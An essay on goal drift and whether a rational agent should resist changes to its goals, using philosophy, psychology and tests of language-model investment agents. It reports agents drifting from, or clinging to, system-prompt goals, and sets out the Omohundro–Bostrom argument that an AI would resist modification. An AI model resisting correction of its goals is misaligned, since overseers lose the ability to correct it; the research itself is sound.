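The man with the device ends up in agony and wishes he had stopped. Gandhi probably ends up with no such regret, because he has lost the values that would cause it. Asking himself how he would feel later would therefore not have warned him. The pianist could be in the same position if each new pupil makes her mind losing practice time a little less. She might be horrified by the idea of forty pupils when she has ten, but hardly mind it by the time she has thirty-five.

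### From a new plan to a new goal

The pianist with forty pupils has given up her plan but not her goal if she would still accept a concert career, as the pianist who stopped auditioning would. The offer would have to come with her old playing ability and her current income, since she might otherwise refuse for practical reasons. If she still refused because she would rather teach, her goal would have changed. The man at setting 1,000 would go back to 0 at once if he could, so his goal has not changed.

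Her answer may change over the years. Suppose at thirty she has forty pupils and still wants above all to perform. Now that she has pupils, habit, contentment, the wish to make sense of her past choices and the loss of other options can all change what she wants. If she were offered a concert career at thirty-one, she would take it immediately. At thirty-four she might ask what would happen to her pupils, and at forty she might turn it down.

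The goal could also change before the plan. A pianist who is already losing interest in performing may take on more pupils for that reason and also end up with forty. We could tell the two cases apart only by asking both pianists every year whether they would accept a concert career. If the first pianist still said yes when she had forty pupils and said no only later, her plan changed before her goal did.

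Leaving a plan doesn't always lead to a new goal. The man who drifted into the law still hated it after thirty years, and nobody is likely to come to like the pain at setting 1,000. A new goal is more likely when the new life includes something worth caring about. Armstrong's person might put off dying year after year and, by the age of a hundred and ten, have great-great-grandchildren whom they want to see grow up. They might then no longer think that a hundred years is enough, even if they never decided which of their two wishes to follow.

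## What keeps long-term goals in place, and how stable they are when measured

Habit, contentment, past choices and small steps can all change a person's goals. If nothing worked against them, few people would keep one goal long enough to finish a degree. To explain why goals last, philosophers have looked mainly at intentions, and psychologists at what people pay attention to once they have chosen something.

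### Intentions that resist reconsideration

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons why people form intentions about the future instead of deciding everything at the last moment. They may not have time to think when they need to act, and settled plans let them coordinate with other people and their own later selves. His example is a flight home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. Once he intends to take it, he has to work out how to get to the airport, and he can rule out the afternoon limousine because he is meeting a friend then.

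This wouldn't work if he kept asking himself whether to fly home. Bratman therefore makes resistance to reconsideration part of what an intention is. People normally don't reopen a question they have settled unless a relevant belief or desire changes, and sometimes not even then. Suppose someone chooses the theatre over a piano concert, then finds at the door that the tickets cost more than expected. They might have chosen the concert if they had known the price, but they may still be right to go in, because rethinking the evening takes effort and could upset other arrangements.

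Suppose the pianist at twenty-five has planned her winter around a competition, then hears of a festival that would suit her better. If switching would gain her 3 units of benefit and rethinking the winter would lose her 5 through missed practice and broken arrangements, she does better not to reconsider, but she should if switching would gain her 10. She can't work this out every time, since working it out is already a way of reconsidering. Bratman thinks people rely on habits instead, and that these habits are reasonable if they serve the person well in the long run. But he thinks a reasonable person reconsiders when a change would obviously be worth the trouble.

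Such habits protect the pianist's plans for the winter better than they protect her wish to perform. When Bratman discusses new information, he assumes that what the person wants for its own sake has stayed the same, whereas drift is a change in what the person wants for its own sake. If the pianist gradually comes to care more about teaching, one of her relevant desires has changed, and that is a normal reason to rethink a plan.

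In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) also separates intentions from ends. Intentions have to fit together, but people often have ends they know they can't all achieve. The pianist can long for both a touring career and a quiet life at home, but she can't sensibly plan on both. Teaching could therefore become an end for her without clashing with her plans, so nothing would prompt her to notice the change.

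### Resolutions

A resolution is a tougher kind of intention, which Richard Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* describes as serving partly to defeat contrary inclinations the person fears they might develop. Someone who planned to eat at one restaurant and switches because another now appeals to them is merely fickle, but someone who resolved to stop smoking and gives in to a cigarette is weak-willed, because their resolution was meant to defeat that desire.

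Sticking to a resolution can also be a fault. Richard Holton imagines resolving, just out of curiosity, to go two days without water. If the thirst turns out to be far worse than expected, carrying on would be stubborn.

He argues that people keep resolutions mainly by refusing to reconsider them. They can remind themselves of a resolution and the reasons for it, but once they suspend it, temptation may overwhelm or corrupt their judgement. He cites the psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could ring a bell and get one cookie, or wait for an adult and get two. Children who could see the cookies were far worse at waiting, even when they were looking at the two they would get for it. The successful ones sang, covered their eyes or made up games, and one fell asleep. These results fit the idea that seeing a cookie makes children reconsider their decision to wait, but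 it may simply have made them want the cookie more.

Richard Holton later added a second intention, which is to let nothing deflect the first. In *Reconsidering Resolutions*, Liberman objects that temptation could undermine the second intention as easily as the first. The objection seems fair in the case of a smoker who has already begun to think that one cigarette wouldn't matter.

Resolutions help even less against drift, because people make them against dangers they foresee. At twenty-five, the pianist might have resolved never to skip practice for a party, but she would hardly have thought to resolve not to grow fond of her pupils. The smoker also expects to regret giving in, whereas the pianist may be glad about her change for the rest of her life.

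Bratman's later work comes closer to describing how a person's wants might be protected. He imagines someone who resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party, knowing that by evening more will seem a good idea and that they would regret it afterwards. He suggests that many people also care about governing their own lives over time. If this person cares about that enough, the concern can lead them to favour stopping at one drink again once they are at the party. He accepts that other ends may outweigh that concern.

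But this concern supports whatever plan a person is pursuing. By thirty-five, the pianist's plans for the next ten years may be all about her pupils. Her wish to govern her own life would then help keep her in teaching.

### Constraints on long activities

Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, asks what rationality requires of people who are partway through something that takes a long time, such as training for a concert career. He proposes two constraints, which in simplified form are:

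1. If you intend to carry on with such an activity, you should believe that you will go on approving of it until it is finished, as long as you remain able to do it.
2. If you have little time to think, remember an earlier intention correctly and believe that it is still justified, you should keep it, unless you form another that you think equally well supported.

A person can satisfy the first constraint by giving up the activity. If the pianist at twenty-five had expected to lose interest in concerts by thirty, she would have had to drop her ten-year plan or change her expectation. The constraint did not require her to keep caring about concerts.

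Under the second constraint, a remembered intention serves as a summary of past reasoning, so the pianist doesn't have to repeat the thinking that led her to audition. She can ask instead whether she is now in a better position to judge. The evening after a bad recital she probably isn't, so she should keep her intention, but after five years of finding out what teaching is like, she may well be. If she has forgotten the intention, this constraint doesn't require her to form it again.

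Ferrero also discusses people whose concerns and principles change. If the change is slight and passing, a timely reminder can bring them back to what they were doing. If it is massive and permanent, as with Derek Parfit's young Russian nobleman whose ideals fade, he thinks they can only treat their future conduct as they would someone else's. The pianist's change doesn't fit neatly into either case. The change in any one month may be small enough for a reminder to work, but after ten years the pianist has a different ambition.

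Ferrero and Bratman disagree about people who have no better reason for one course than for another. Jean-Paul Sartre's student must either stay with his mother or leave to fight for the Free French, and both discuss his case or similar ones. Suppose he decides to stay and then, with no new reason, decides to leave. Bratman thinks this makes him less self-governing over time. Ferrero sees nothing irrational in a single switch, though someone who kept switching would waste a great deal of effort. Even if Bratman is right, the student's decision to stay gives him a reason to keep to that plan, but it need not make him care more about his mother.

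In *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, Makowski (2016) adds a norm for plans that people abandon without reconsidering them. This is closer to how people behave when their long-term goals drift, but the norm again concerns plans.

Sticking to a plan can indirectly protect the goal behind it. A musician who keeps practising keeps having the experiences that made her love performing. But sticking to a plan can also lead to a change in goals. The pianist's twenty hours of teaching were part of her plan to become a performer. If she had been readier to reconsider that plan, she might have taken the job in the music shop and never come to care about teaching.

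### Why people hold on to goals they have chosen

Eleanor Holton and colleagues, in their review of stubborn goals, use "goal" for any desired outcome that guides sustained behaviour. Cooking lasagne tonight counts. They argue that persistence has three useful functions, even when it looks irrational in a laboratory:

- It saves mental effort. Someone who settles on lasagne in the morning can ignore the ingredients for every other dish.
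- It shields a decision from passing temptations, such as the takeaway next door.
- It supplies motivation when the real benefits of an activity are too distant to guide the next step, as with the footballer who wants to score.

The review describes an experiment in which adults and children became committed to a goal before they had spent any time or money on it. They chose between two goals to pursue later, and learned what each would require either before or after choosing. Those who had already chosen tended to stay with their choice when they learned the requirements. Selecting a goal seems to have been enough to commit them, without the sunk costs (time or money already spent) that people often use to explain stubbornness.

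In another study, participants moved step by step towards a goal they had chosen while the values of that goal and its alternatives kept changing. Sometimes they should have switched goals. As they progressed, they took less notice of improvements in the alternatives but still reacted when their own goal lost value. The most committed participants were also worse at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives.

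This kind of attention should slow any drift that starts with the appeal of something new. A performer who hardly notices how much her friends enjoy teaching is unlikely to be drawn to it. But if she teaches anyway to pay the rent, the same attention may not stop her from changing, and it could keep her from noticing the change.

Suppose the pianist at first values performing at 8 and teaching at 4. She tracks only how much she values performing, and considers alternatives only if that falls below 6. Over ten years, performing stays at 8 while teaching rises by half a point a year to 9. She doesn't notice, and still thinks of herself as a performer. Then a miserable season of auditions lowers performing to 5, so she considers alternatives and finds she would much rather teach. She may think one bad season changed her mind, but most of the change had already happened.

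If performing had instead lost half a point a year while teaching stayed at 4, she would have considered alternatives in the fifth year. Performing would still have been ahead by 5.5 to 4, so she would have kept performing. The gap closes at the same speed in both cases, but she notices only when performing gets worse.

Commitment can also lead people to the activities that later replace their goal. The review reports that people are flexible about means but rigid about goals. If the shop has run out of lasagne sheets, the cook drives to another shop instead of making something else. Similarly, the pianist who can't live on concert fees starts teaching to pay for practice instead of asking whether she still wants to perform.

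How far this applies to careers is uncertain. The laboratory goals were small and chosen from options the researchers supplied, and people may well look at the alternatives more often over ten years than during an experiment.

### How stable adults' values are

Psychologists have followed the same adults for years to see whether their values change. In this research, values are broad priorities, such as security, achievement or the welfare of others, which people rate for importance. The studies report two main kinds of stability, and values can show one without the other.

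Suppose four musicians rate the importance of success at twenty-five and again at thirty-five. The table shows two ways their ratings could change.

| | At 25 | At 35, first case | At 35, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Cleo | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Dan | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's earlier and later scores. In the first case it is 1, the highest possible, because the musicians keep their positions relative to one another, even though the average has fallen. In the second case it is −1 because their order has reversed, even though the average hasn't changed.

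Even perfect rank-order stability doesn't mean that people kept their priorities. Suppose each of the four musicians rates helping others one point below success at twenty-five. By thirty-five, each rates success a point lower and helping others a point higher, so all four now put helping others first. The rank-order stability of both values is still 1, because it compares people with each other on each value and doesn't compare the values within one person.

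Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 people aged 25 to 75 over three years. Their value priorities were highly stable. The exception was women's conservation values, which concern tradition and stability and were most stable at about age 50 and less so afterwards.

Younger adults seem somewhat more changeable. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (2016), questioned 270 people aged 20 to 28 three times at four-year intervals. Rank-order stability averaged 0.69 across ten values over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four.

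A correlation of 0.69 still allows a good deal of individual change. If scores are equally spread out on both occasions, the standard deviation of the changes is about 0.79 times that of the scores. Some of this apparent change is measurement noise. If answers to the same questionnaire on two successive days correlated at 0.8, a figure chosen only for illustration, the correlation of 0.69 would rise to about 0.86 with the noise removed.

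Schuster and colleagues' review, *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, covers 19 publications and 25 groups of adults. It found moderate to high rank-order stability of values, even when people went through potentially life-changing transitions. Values changed slightly, but seldom in the direction expected from theories or comparisons between age groups.

Comparisons between age groups are still common. PsyPost's *How your personal values change as you age* describes a large study in which older people cared more about conservation and stability, and younger people more about openness and their own advancement. This difference could arise because people change with age, or because people born in different decades had different values all along.

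Values may look less stable in longer studies. Sociotype's *How Your Values Change Over a Lifetime*, a popular summary, reports that research on two German panels covering more than 25 years concluded that adults' values are not stable across the lifespan. This needn't conflict with the three-year results. If the correlation over each three-year period were 0.9 and each period's changes were independent of the last, the correlation over 24 years would be about 0.43.

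The changes also follow a pattern, so they are unlikely to be only noise. *The structure of intraindividual value change* (Bardi and colleagues, 2009) reports four longitudinal studies in which a rise in one value tended to come with slight rises in compatible values and falls in conflicting ones. So a musician who came to care more about other people's welfare would probably come to care a little less about status.

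But values are broader than long-term goals. The pianist might rate achievement and the welfare of others exactly the same at twenty-five and thirty-five, even though she has found a different way of life that expresses both. Whether this counts as drift depends on whether she wanted to perform for its own sake or only as a way to achieve something, which a questionnaire about values doesn't measure.

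### What the questionnaires don't record

A change in how someone rates a goal doesn't show whether they decided to change. Two people's ratings for helping others might both rise from 4 to 7, one because she volunteered for a year in order to become less selfish, the other because she took a hospital job for the pay and came to care about the patients without setting out to.

Bardi and Goodwin (2011) come closer to this distinction in *The Dual Route to Value Change*. They propose that a person's values can change by an automatic route, through the influence of their surroundings and without deliberate thought, or by an effortful route, through conscious thought about those values. The pianist's values might change automatically if she spent her days among people who admired good teachers, or effortfully if a colleague's argument made her think hard about what concerts were for.

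These two routes don't match drift and decision exactly. Thinking hard about an argument can change someone who didn't set out to change, so the effortful route can also lead to drift. Character planning can also use the automatic route, as when someone who wants to care more about music moves in with musicians so that their company will have that effect.

In their review, Schuster and colleagues also mention preliminary experiments in which researchers changed people's values. If the participants hadn't been trying to change and the effect lasted, these experiments would be good evidence that values can shift without a decision. To find out how often this happens outside a laboratory, researchers could run a long-term study and ask people each year what they cared about and what they were trying to become.

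### Tests of language-model agents

At the end of his 1992 paper, Bratman suggests that designers could give an artificial planner a strict rule against reconsidering, even when a reflective person would find it absurd to carry on. Today's AI agents are often language models that use software tools to carry out tasks, and they usually receive their goals as written instructions. Researchers have begun to test how long these agents keep to their goals.

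In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) evaluated what they call goal drift by putting four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They used a system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a task, to tell each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then bought and sold shares each quarter. The researchers made sure the shares that served one goal didn't serve the other.

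In some runs, the agents received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal, but no direct instruction to change. In others, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit temporarily as a means of reducing emissions later, and to switch back once the fund reached a certain size. These runs tested whether pursuing the means could displace the original goal. Some runs combined both methods.

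Arike and colleagues scored drift by comparing each run with a run in which the agent had the same goal but faced no pressure. If the agent put 80 per cent of its available money into the right shares without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure, the score for drift through action was 0.2. A separate score for drift through inaction measured how many of the wrong shares the agent failed to sell after it should have switched back.

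When agents were under pressure and the prompt stated their goal plainly, those told to maximise profits had action scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions had scores between 0.25 and 0.37. The scores fell sharply when the prompt said that the assigned goal was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other one.

That stronger wording didn't prevent drift when agents had to switch back from a temporary goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, and drifted only slightly through inaction after 64 quarters. In general, agents were better at not buying more of the wrong shares than at selling the ones they already held.

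To find out why, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking period with a single long message of repeated text. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the original instruction didn't seem to be the main cause. When they instead kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that agents tend to copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

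### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment test with newer models. It used a simpler score, which for a fully invested fund is the share of its money in the wrong companies, so a fund with 30 per cent in the wrong companies scores 0.3. Unlike the earlier score, this one returns to zero if the agent corrects itself.

With a goal of maximising profits, all the newer models drifted very little or not at all through 30 quarters of pressure. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, did drift. The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had them manage the fund for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually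 identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently kept to the goal.

In the hardest version, the models received a record in which GPT-4o mini had pursued a temporary goal of cutting emissions for 32 quarters and had then failed to return fully to the goal of profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others invested new money in the right shares but kept the old ones, even though the prompt told them to use the whole budget.

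Menon and colleagues also ran a hospital version, in which agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged them to put the sickest first. In this version, most models recovered much better from an inherited record. The researchers think this may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Inherited drift therefore depends a lot on the task. The models tested were released by 2025, and the results may not hold for later ones.

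### Whether the agents' goals changed

Neither test shows that an agent acquired a new goal. Arike and colleagues say they study behaviour and make no claims about what goes on inside the models. This matters because, in their test with random strings, an agent that only copied the meaningless replies couldn't buy any shares. It would get the highest possible drift score for abandoning its task, even though it hadn't acquired another goal.

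The agents that named the right goal but kept the wrong shares look more like people who fail to carry out a plan. Other agents may have followed a different instruction. When Menon and colleagues put one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user's message, the Gemini models mostly followed the user, even though they had resisted ordinary pressure well. Qwen3-235B was better at following the system prompt but readily inherited drift. So how well an agent followed its system prompt was a poor guide to whether it would drift.

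One of the tests counts persistence as drift. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. They were failing to follow the current instruction, but a person who did the same might seem stubbornly attached to their original goal.

The best evidence for a changed goal, rather than just a failure to sell some shares, comes from asking the agents what their goal is. At the end of Arike and colleagues' combined test, GPT-4o mini described a goal other than its original one in a large majority of runs, and across the models such answers were associated with higher drift scores. But an agent that copies its earlier behaviour might also infer its goal from that behaviour, much as people seem to infer what they like from what they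 believe they have chosen.

Removing the record of past trades and the messages, while leaving the choice of investments open, would better show which goal the agent pursued. If it went back to behaving as it had before the test, the change had depended on the text in its context and hadn't lasted. Arike and colleagues also recommend studying goals that models acquire in training, since their experiments covered only goals given in a prompt.

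## Whether a rational agent should resist a change in its goals

Suppose someone had warned the pianist at twenty-five that giving lessons would eventually make her want to teach more than anything else. She could have protected her wish to perform by taking the job in the music shop instead. Whether she should have depends on whether the choice should be based on the goals she had at twenty-five, the goals she would have at thirty-five, or some combination.

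### Keeping a goal in order to reach it

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for resisting. They were writing about advanced AI, but the argument should apply to any agent that acts on goals. As *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises it, an agent is more likely to achieve its end if its future versions pursue the same end. *Institutional AI* (2026) still relies on this idea to explain why a capable AI system might try to avoid modification. In steps, the argument is:

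1. An agent chooses by the goals it has when it chooses.
2. What it does later will depend on the goals it has then.
3. It will usually do more for its present goals if it still has them.
4. So, other things being equal, it should choose a future in which it keeps them.

Suppose the pianist, at twenty-five, is comparing two jobs over the next ten years. By her present goals, a year of performing is worth 8 if she works in the shop and 9 if she teaches, because teaching pays better. But after five years of teaching she will lose interest in concerts and only teach, and a year like that is worth 2 by her present goals. The shop job is worth 10 × 8 = 80 in total and the teaching job 5 × 9 + 5 × 2 = 55, so she should take the shop job.

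She shouldn't always protect her goal, though. If the chance that lessons will change her is p, teaching is worth 90 − 35p on average. That beats 80 as long as p is below about 29 per cent, so she should accept a small risk of losing her goal in return for better pay. Gallow's conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence* is similarly modest. Even if we pick an agent's basic desires at random, decision theory biases the agent towards choices that preserve them, but other considerations can outweigh that bias.

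An agent can have reason to keep a goal even if the goal isn't a good one. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes an AI that wants only to make paperclips and considers whether to care about ecosystems instead. It should choose whichever goal would lead to more paperclips, which is usually the goal it already has. Most people have more than one goal. The pianist at twenty-five also wants to be happy and useful, and those goals may give her reason to let her wish to perform fade.

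Even the paperclip maker should sometimes accept a change in its goal. In an example from the same paper, a more powerful AI kidnaps it and orders it to change its goal. If obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing, it should obey.

### Giving up a goal in order to reach it

MacIntosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, gives simpler examples. In one, you have no marbles and want as many as you can get from a man who owns many. He is tired of guarding them, so he offers you five if you come to want exactly five, because then you won't try to steal the rest. If you keep wanting as many as possible, you get none. Five marbles would satisfy your original desire better than none, so MacIntosh thinks you should give that desire up.

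On his view, it is rational to keep your preferences only if having different ones would not do more to bring about what you now prefer. In the toxin puzzle, where wanting to drink a toxin will earn you $1 million, he concludes that you should come to want to drink it, with the help of hypnosis if necessary. A pianist who shakes at auditions because she wants a concert career so badly may be in a similar position, since caring less about the career could help her get it.

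MacIntosh's verdict is harder to accept if the man will give you five marbles only once you hate marbles. You would end up with five and wish you had none. He replies that the change still serves the wish you have when you choose, and that you can't base your choice on a wish you don't yet have.

MacIntosh argues that getting many marbles later can satisfy your present desire for them, even if you no longer want them by then. His example is life insurance, which a parent buys to keep the family out of poverty after the parent's death, when the parent will have no preferences at all. If a preference had to last until the event that satisfied it, buying the policy would make no sense. He concludes that rational people try to bring about what they now want, whether or not they will still want it when it happens.

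Suppose someone wants to spend all their money on films but knows that at fifty they will wish they had bought a house. MacIntosh thinks rationality doesn't require them to save unless they now care about what they will want at fifty. They can't follow both their present and future rankings, since the two conflict, but this doesn't show that they must ignore either. A parent whose two children want different holidays can't satisfy both, but can still consider how much each child minds.

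MacIntosh also considers whether someone with new preferences is still the same person. He thinks so if the new preferences developed rationally from the old ones, as when a peaceful ruler comes to want revenge because wanting it will deter an attack. If someone rewires the ruler's brain by force, we might say that a new person has replaced the old one. Drift falls between these cases, because the pianist didn't reason her way into loving her pupils and nobody brainwashed her. She is plainly the same person at thirty-five, so people can survive some changes in preference that aren't rational in his sense.

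### The timing problem

Omohundro, Bostrom and MacIntosh all judge whether an agent should change its goals by the goals it has now. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. The case for goal preservation concerns means-rationality, so it works only if an agent that drops a goal fails to take a required means to a goal it has. They argue that such an agent does not fail in this way.

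Suppose the pianist has an audition on Monday. On Sunday night she gives up her wish to perform, and on Monday she stays in bed. She never misses an audition while she still wants to perform, because she gave up that goal before the audition took place. Southan and his co-authors accept that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, but they deny that giving it up is irrational.

A critic can reply that she acted irrationally on Sunday, because she still wanted to perform and knew that dropping the goal would keep her from the audition. If she had torn up her only train ticket that day, that would have been irrational even before she missed the train.

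They answer that a goal is a special kind of means. If she tears up the ticket, on Monday she will want to perform but be unable to get there, whereas if she drops the goal, she will never fail at something she still wants.

MacIntosh's life insurance example counts heavily against this answer. A parent who lets the policy lapse will be dead when the family needs the money, so they will never be failing at something they still want. But they have still neglected what their goal required, because they wanted the family to be safe, not just to avoid having a disappointed wish.

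How the two jobs compare depends greatly on how an agent judges its future. Suppose each year of teaching is worth 10 to the pianist once she has come to love it.

| | Music shop | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| All ten years, by her goals at twenty-five | 80 | 55 |
| The coming year only, by her goals at twenty-five | 8 | 9 |
| Each year by the goals she has in that year | 80 | 95 |

If she judges all ten years by her present goals, she resists the change. If she looks only one year ahead, she takes the teaching job and loses her goal without considering the loss. If she judges each year by that year's goals, she welcomes the change. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument assumes an agent that judges its whole future by its present goals, and the timing problem doesn't seem to affect such an agent.

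But Southan and his co-authors may still be right that having a goal doesn't commit anyone to keeping it. A runner who finds marathon training too hard can train harder or give up the marathon, and neither choice is irrational. So we should expect an agent to preserve its goals if it cares now about what happens after they change, but we shouldn't require this of every rational agent.

### Judging a whole life

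The pianist at thirty-five could ask why the goals she had at twenty-five should count for more than the ones she has now. In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) doesn't give priority to the goals a person has at any one time. He describes a man who achieves everything he planned in his youth, then looks back in old age and thinks he wasted his time. Bricker wants a ranking of lives that takes into account the man's views both in youth and in old age. He calls people prudent if they lead the best life open to them by this ranking, and he leaves aside whether it is rational to be prudent.

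Some conflicts between earlier and later wants are only apparent. Bricker imagines ordering a huge dinner and wanting to have dessert afterwards, though by then he will be too full to want it. If he wants dessert only on condition that he still wants it when it comes, skipping it doesn't frustrate that desire. Southan et al. are right that losing a desire that is conditional on its own persistence does no harm by that desire's own standard.

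Other desires have no such condition. A man has spent his life trying to write a masterpiece that will make him famous after his death. He finishes it just as he falls fatally ill, and his last act must be to send it to a publisher or leave it where nobody will find it. He then discovers that he no longer cares about fame. Bricker thinks that if someone had asked the man in his youth whether to leave this decision to his altered later self, he would have said "definitely not!", and so his earlier wish still counts.

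To weigh such wishes, Bricker supposes that at each time a person rates every life open to them with a number. The value of a life is the average of the ratings they give it over the years they live. Suppose the writer lives for fifty years. For forty-nine of them he rates a life in which the book appears 10 points above one in which it doesn't, and in his last year he reverses the rating. The average is (49 × 10 − 10) ÷ 50 = 9.6 points in favour of publishing. Bricker notes that on another conception of prudence only present and future wants matter, so the writer shouldn't publish.

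He uses an average because a total can rank a longer life higher even when the person living it thinks the extra time makes it worse. In his example, a man with an incurable illness can die at fifty or at fifty-one, after a final year of severe decline. In every year of either life, the man rates the shorter life at 101 and the longer at 100. The totals are 5,050 for the shorter life and 5,100 for the longer, so they rank the longer life higher even though he prefers the shorter one. The averages, 101 and 100, match his preference.

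A choice can also change the preferences that go into the average. Bricker therefore rates each life by the preferences the person would have in that life. To show why we shouldn't judge every life by the preferences the person ends up with, he imagines a pill that turns someone into the willing slave of a cruel master and makes them prefer whatever happens to anything that could have happened. Suppose the slave rates their own life at −50 and a free life at −60, but would have rated the free life at 40 if they had stayed free. Judged by the slave's preferences, taking the pill was the better choice. Bricker instead compares −50 with 40, which makes staying free better.

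His main example is a would-be philosopher whose only job offer is in the Black Hills of Wyoming. If he turns it down, he will drive a taxi in New York. He dislikes the idea of country life, and if he stays in New York he always will. If he moves, he will soon prefer rodeos to symphonies and be much more satisfied than he would have been as a taxi driver.

Suppose he decides at twenty-five and lives to seventy-five. Before the decision, he rates the New York life at 40 and the Wyoming life at 10. If he stays, these ratings never change. If he moves, he rates the Wyoming life at 100 and the New York life at 10 from then on, so his rating of the Wyoming life averages (25 × 10 + 50 × 100) ÷ 75 = 70 over his lifetime.

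| | New York life | Wyoming life |
|---|---|---|
| By the preferences he has if he stays | 40 | 10 |
| By the preferences he has if he moves | 20 | 70 |

The taxi driver will prefer the life he got whether he moves to Wyoming or stays, so asking which life he would prefer afterwards doesn't show which choice is better. Bricker instead compares the rating he would give his own life if he stayed, 40, with the rating he would give it if he moved, 70, and concludes that moving is more prudent. If the offer came at sixty, though, the Wyoming life would average only (60 × 10 + 15 × 100) ÷ 75 = 28, and he should stay.

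By the same reasoning, it seems a person should take a complacency pill, which would make them completely satisfied with whatever happens to them. Bricker considers letting all of a person's possible selves vote on taking it, since most of them would find such a life contemptible. He rejects this because a person's possible selves include one for every mistake they could have made, and he sees no reason to care what those selves think. He instead argues that a sharp enough break in someone's preferences amounts to death, so the satisfied person afterwards wouldn't be the one who took the pill.

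That answer doesn't help with gradual change. Most people would still object to the pill if it took twenty years to work and caused no sharp break. Bricker suspects that personal identity comes in degrees, which might let him discount the later years. But then he would also have to discount the later years of a pianist who slowly came to love teaching for good reasons. He also assumes that we can compare utilities across different sets of preferences, which von Weizsäcker denies.

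### Giving past and future selves a say

Richard Pettigrew also treats a person as a series of selves with different wants. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), he summarises his proposal that the self making a decision should use a weighted average of the utilities of past, present and future selves. Unlike Bricker's average, which weights every year equally, Pettigrew's can give some selves more weight than others.

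Suppose the pianist's selves value two possible lives as follows. The future self in each row is the one that life would produce.

| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life of performing | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Life of teaching | 2 | 3 | 10 |

With weights of 0.2 for the past, 0.5 for the present and 0.3 for the future, performing scores 7.7 and teaching 4.9. With weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, teaching scores 7.8 and performing 7.3. Pettigrew leaves the choice of weights open here, including whether past selves must count at all. Until someone settles how to choose them, his method can be used to identify what the disagreement is about but not to resolve it.

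He considers asking which preferences the person would prefer to have. His example is someone without children who loves their friends and their work at an evening club for disabled adults. If they adopted a child, they would come to care more about the child. They would rather keep their current priorities now, but as a parent they would be glad to have a parent's priorities. The person would therefore answer this question differently before and after adopting, as with the original question.

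Later approval can also come from manipulation. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push that person into adopting. The person later discovers the manipulation but is glad of it because they love the child. Giving future selves a large weight would strongly favour what happened, but the government still seems to have violated the person's autonomy. If a covert influence had made the pianist love teaching, her contentment at thirty-five would be equally poor evidence that the influence was acceptable.

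L. A. Paul raises a more basic objection, that people often can't fill in the column for the future self. Someone who has never been a parent can't know what parenthood will be like for them, and it may change what they care about. They could ask other parents and put probabilities on how much they would value it, as in Cyert and DeGroot's model, but Paul thinks choosing a life this way neglects the person's own point of view. She suggests they ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become.

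Paul's objection limits how precisely anyone can apply Bricker's or Pettigrew's method, but a rough estimate is often enough. If nearly all the teachers the pianist meets love their work and used to be like her, she has some evidence about her future self even though she can't imagine being that self. Paul's own suggestion requires the pianist to see that she is choosing whether to discover a new life, and she probably doesn't see this when a parent phones to ask her to take one more pupil.

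### Better, worse and merely different selves

A fixed set of weights doesn't account for why someone changed. In *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn first asks whether a possible future self's point of view would be better than the present self's, worse, or not comparable with it.

He gives the example of travelling to a dinner party in the country, where he expects to get drunk. Counting money, bother and danger together, a taxi both ways costs him 40. If he drives there, he can either take a taxi home, for a total cost of 30, or drive home. Sober, he puts the cost of driving both ways at 50, but he knows that by the end of the evening he will dismiss the risks, put it at 5 and drive. He would take the car if he trusted his drunken judgement, but he trusts his sober judgement, so he compares 50 with 40 and orders a taxi before he leaves.

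For changes in what a person wants for its own sake, Spohn's advice is roughly this:

- If the new self would be worse, judge its choices by your present standards, and avoid becoming it unless that costs too much.
- If it would be better, trust its standards and try to become it.
- If the two can't be compared, judge each by its own standards and choose the one that expects to do better.

If the pianist thinks that losing interest in concerts would make her a worse judge of her life, she should therefore take the shop job, which scores 80 against 55 for teaching. If she thinks her later self would be neither a better nor a worse judge, she should teach, which scores 95 against 80 for the shop job. When the two selves can't be compared, this advice is much like Bricker's about Wyoming.

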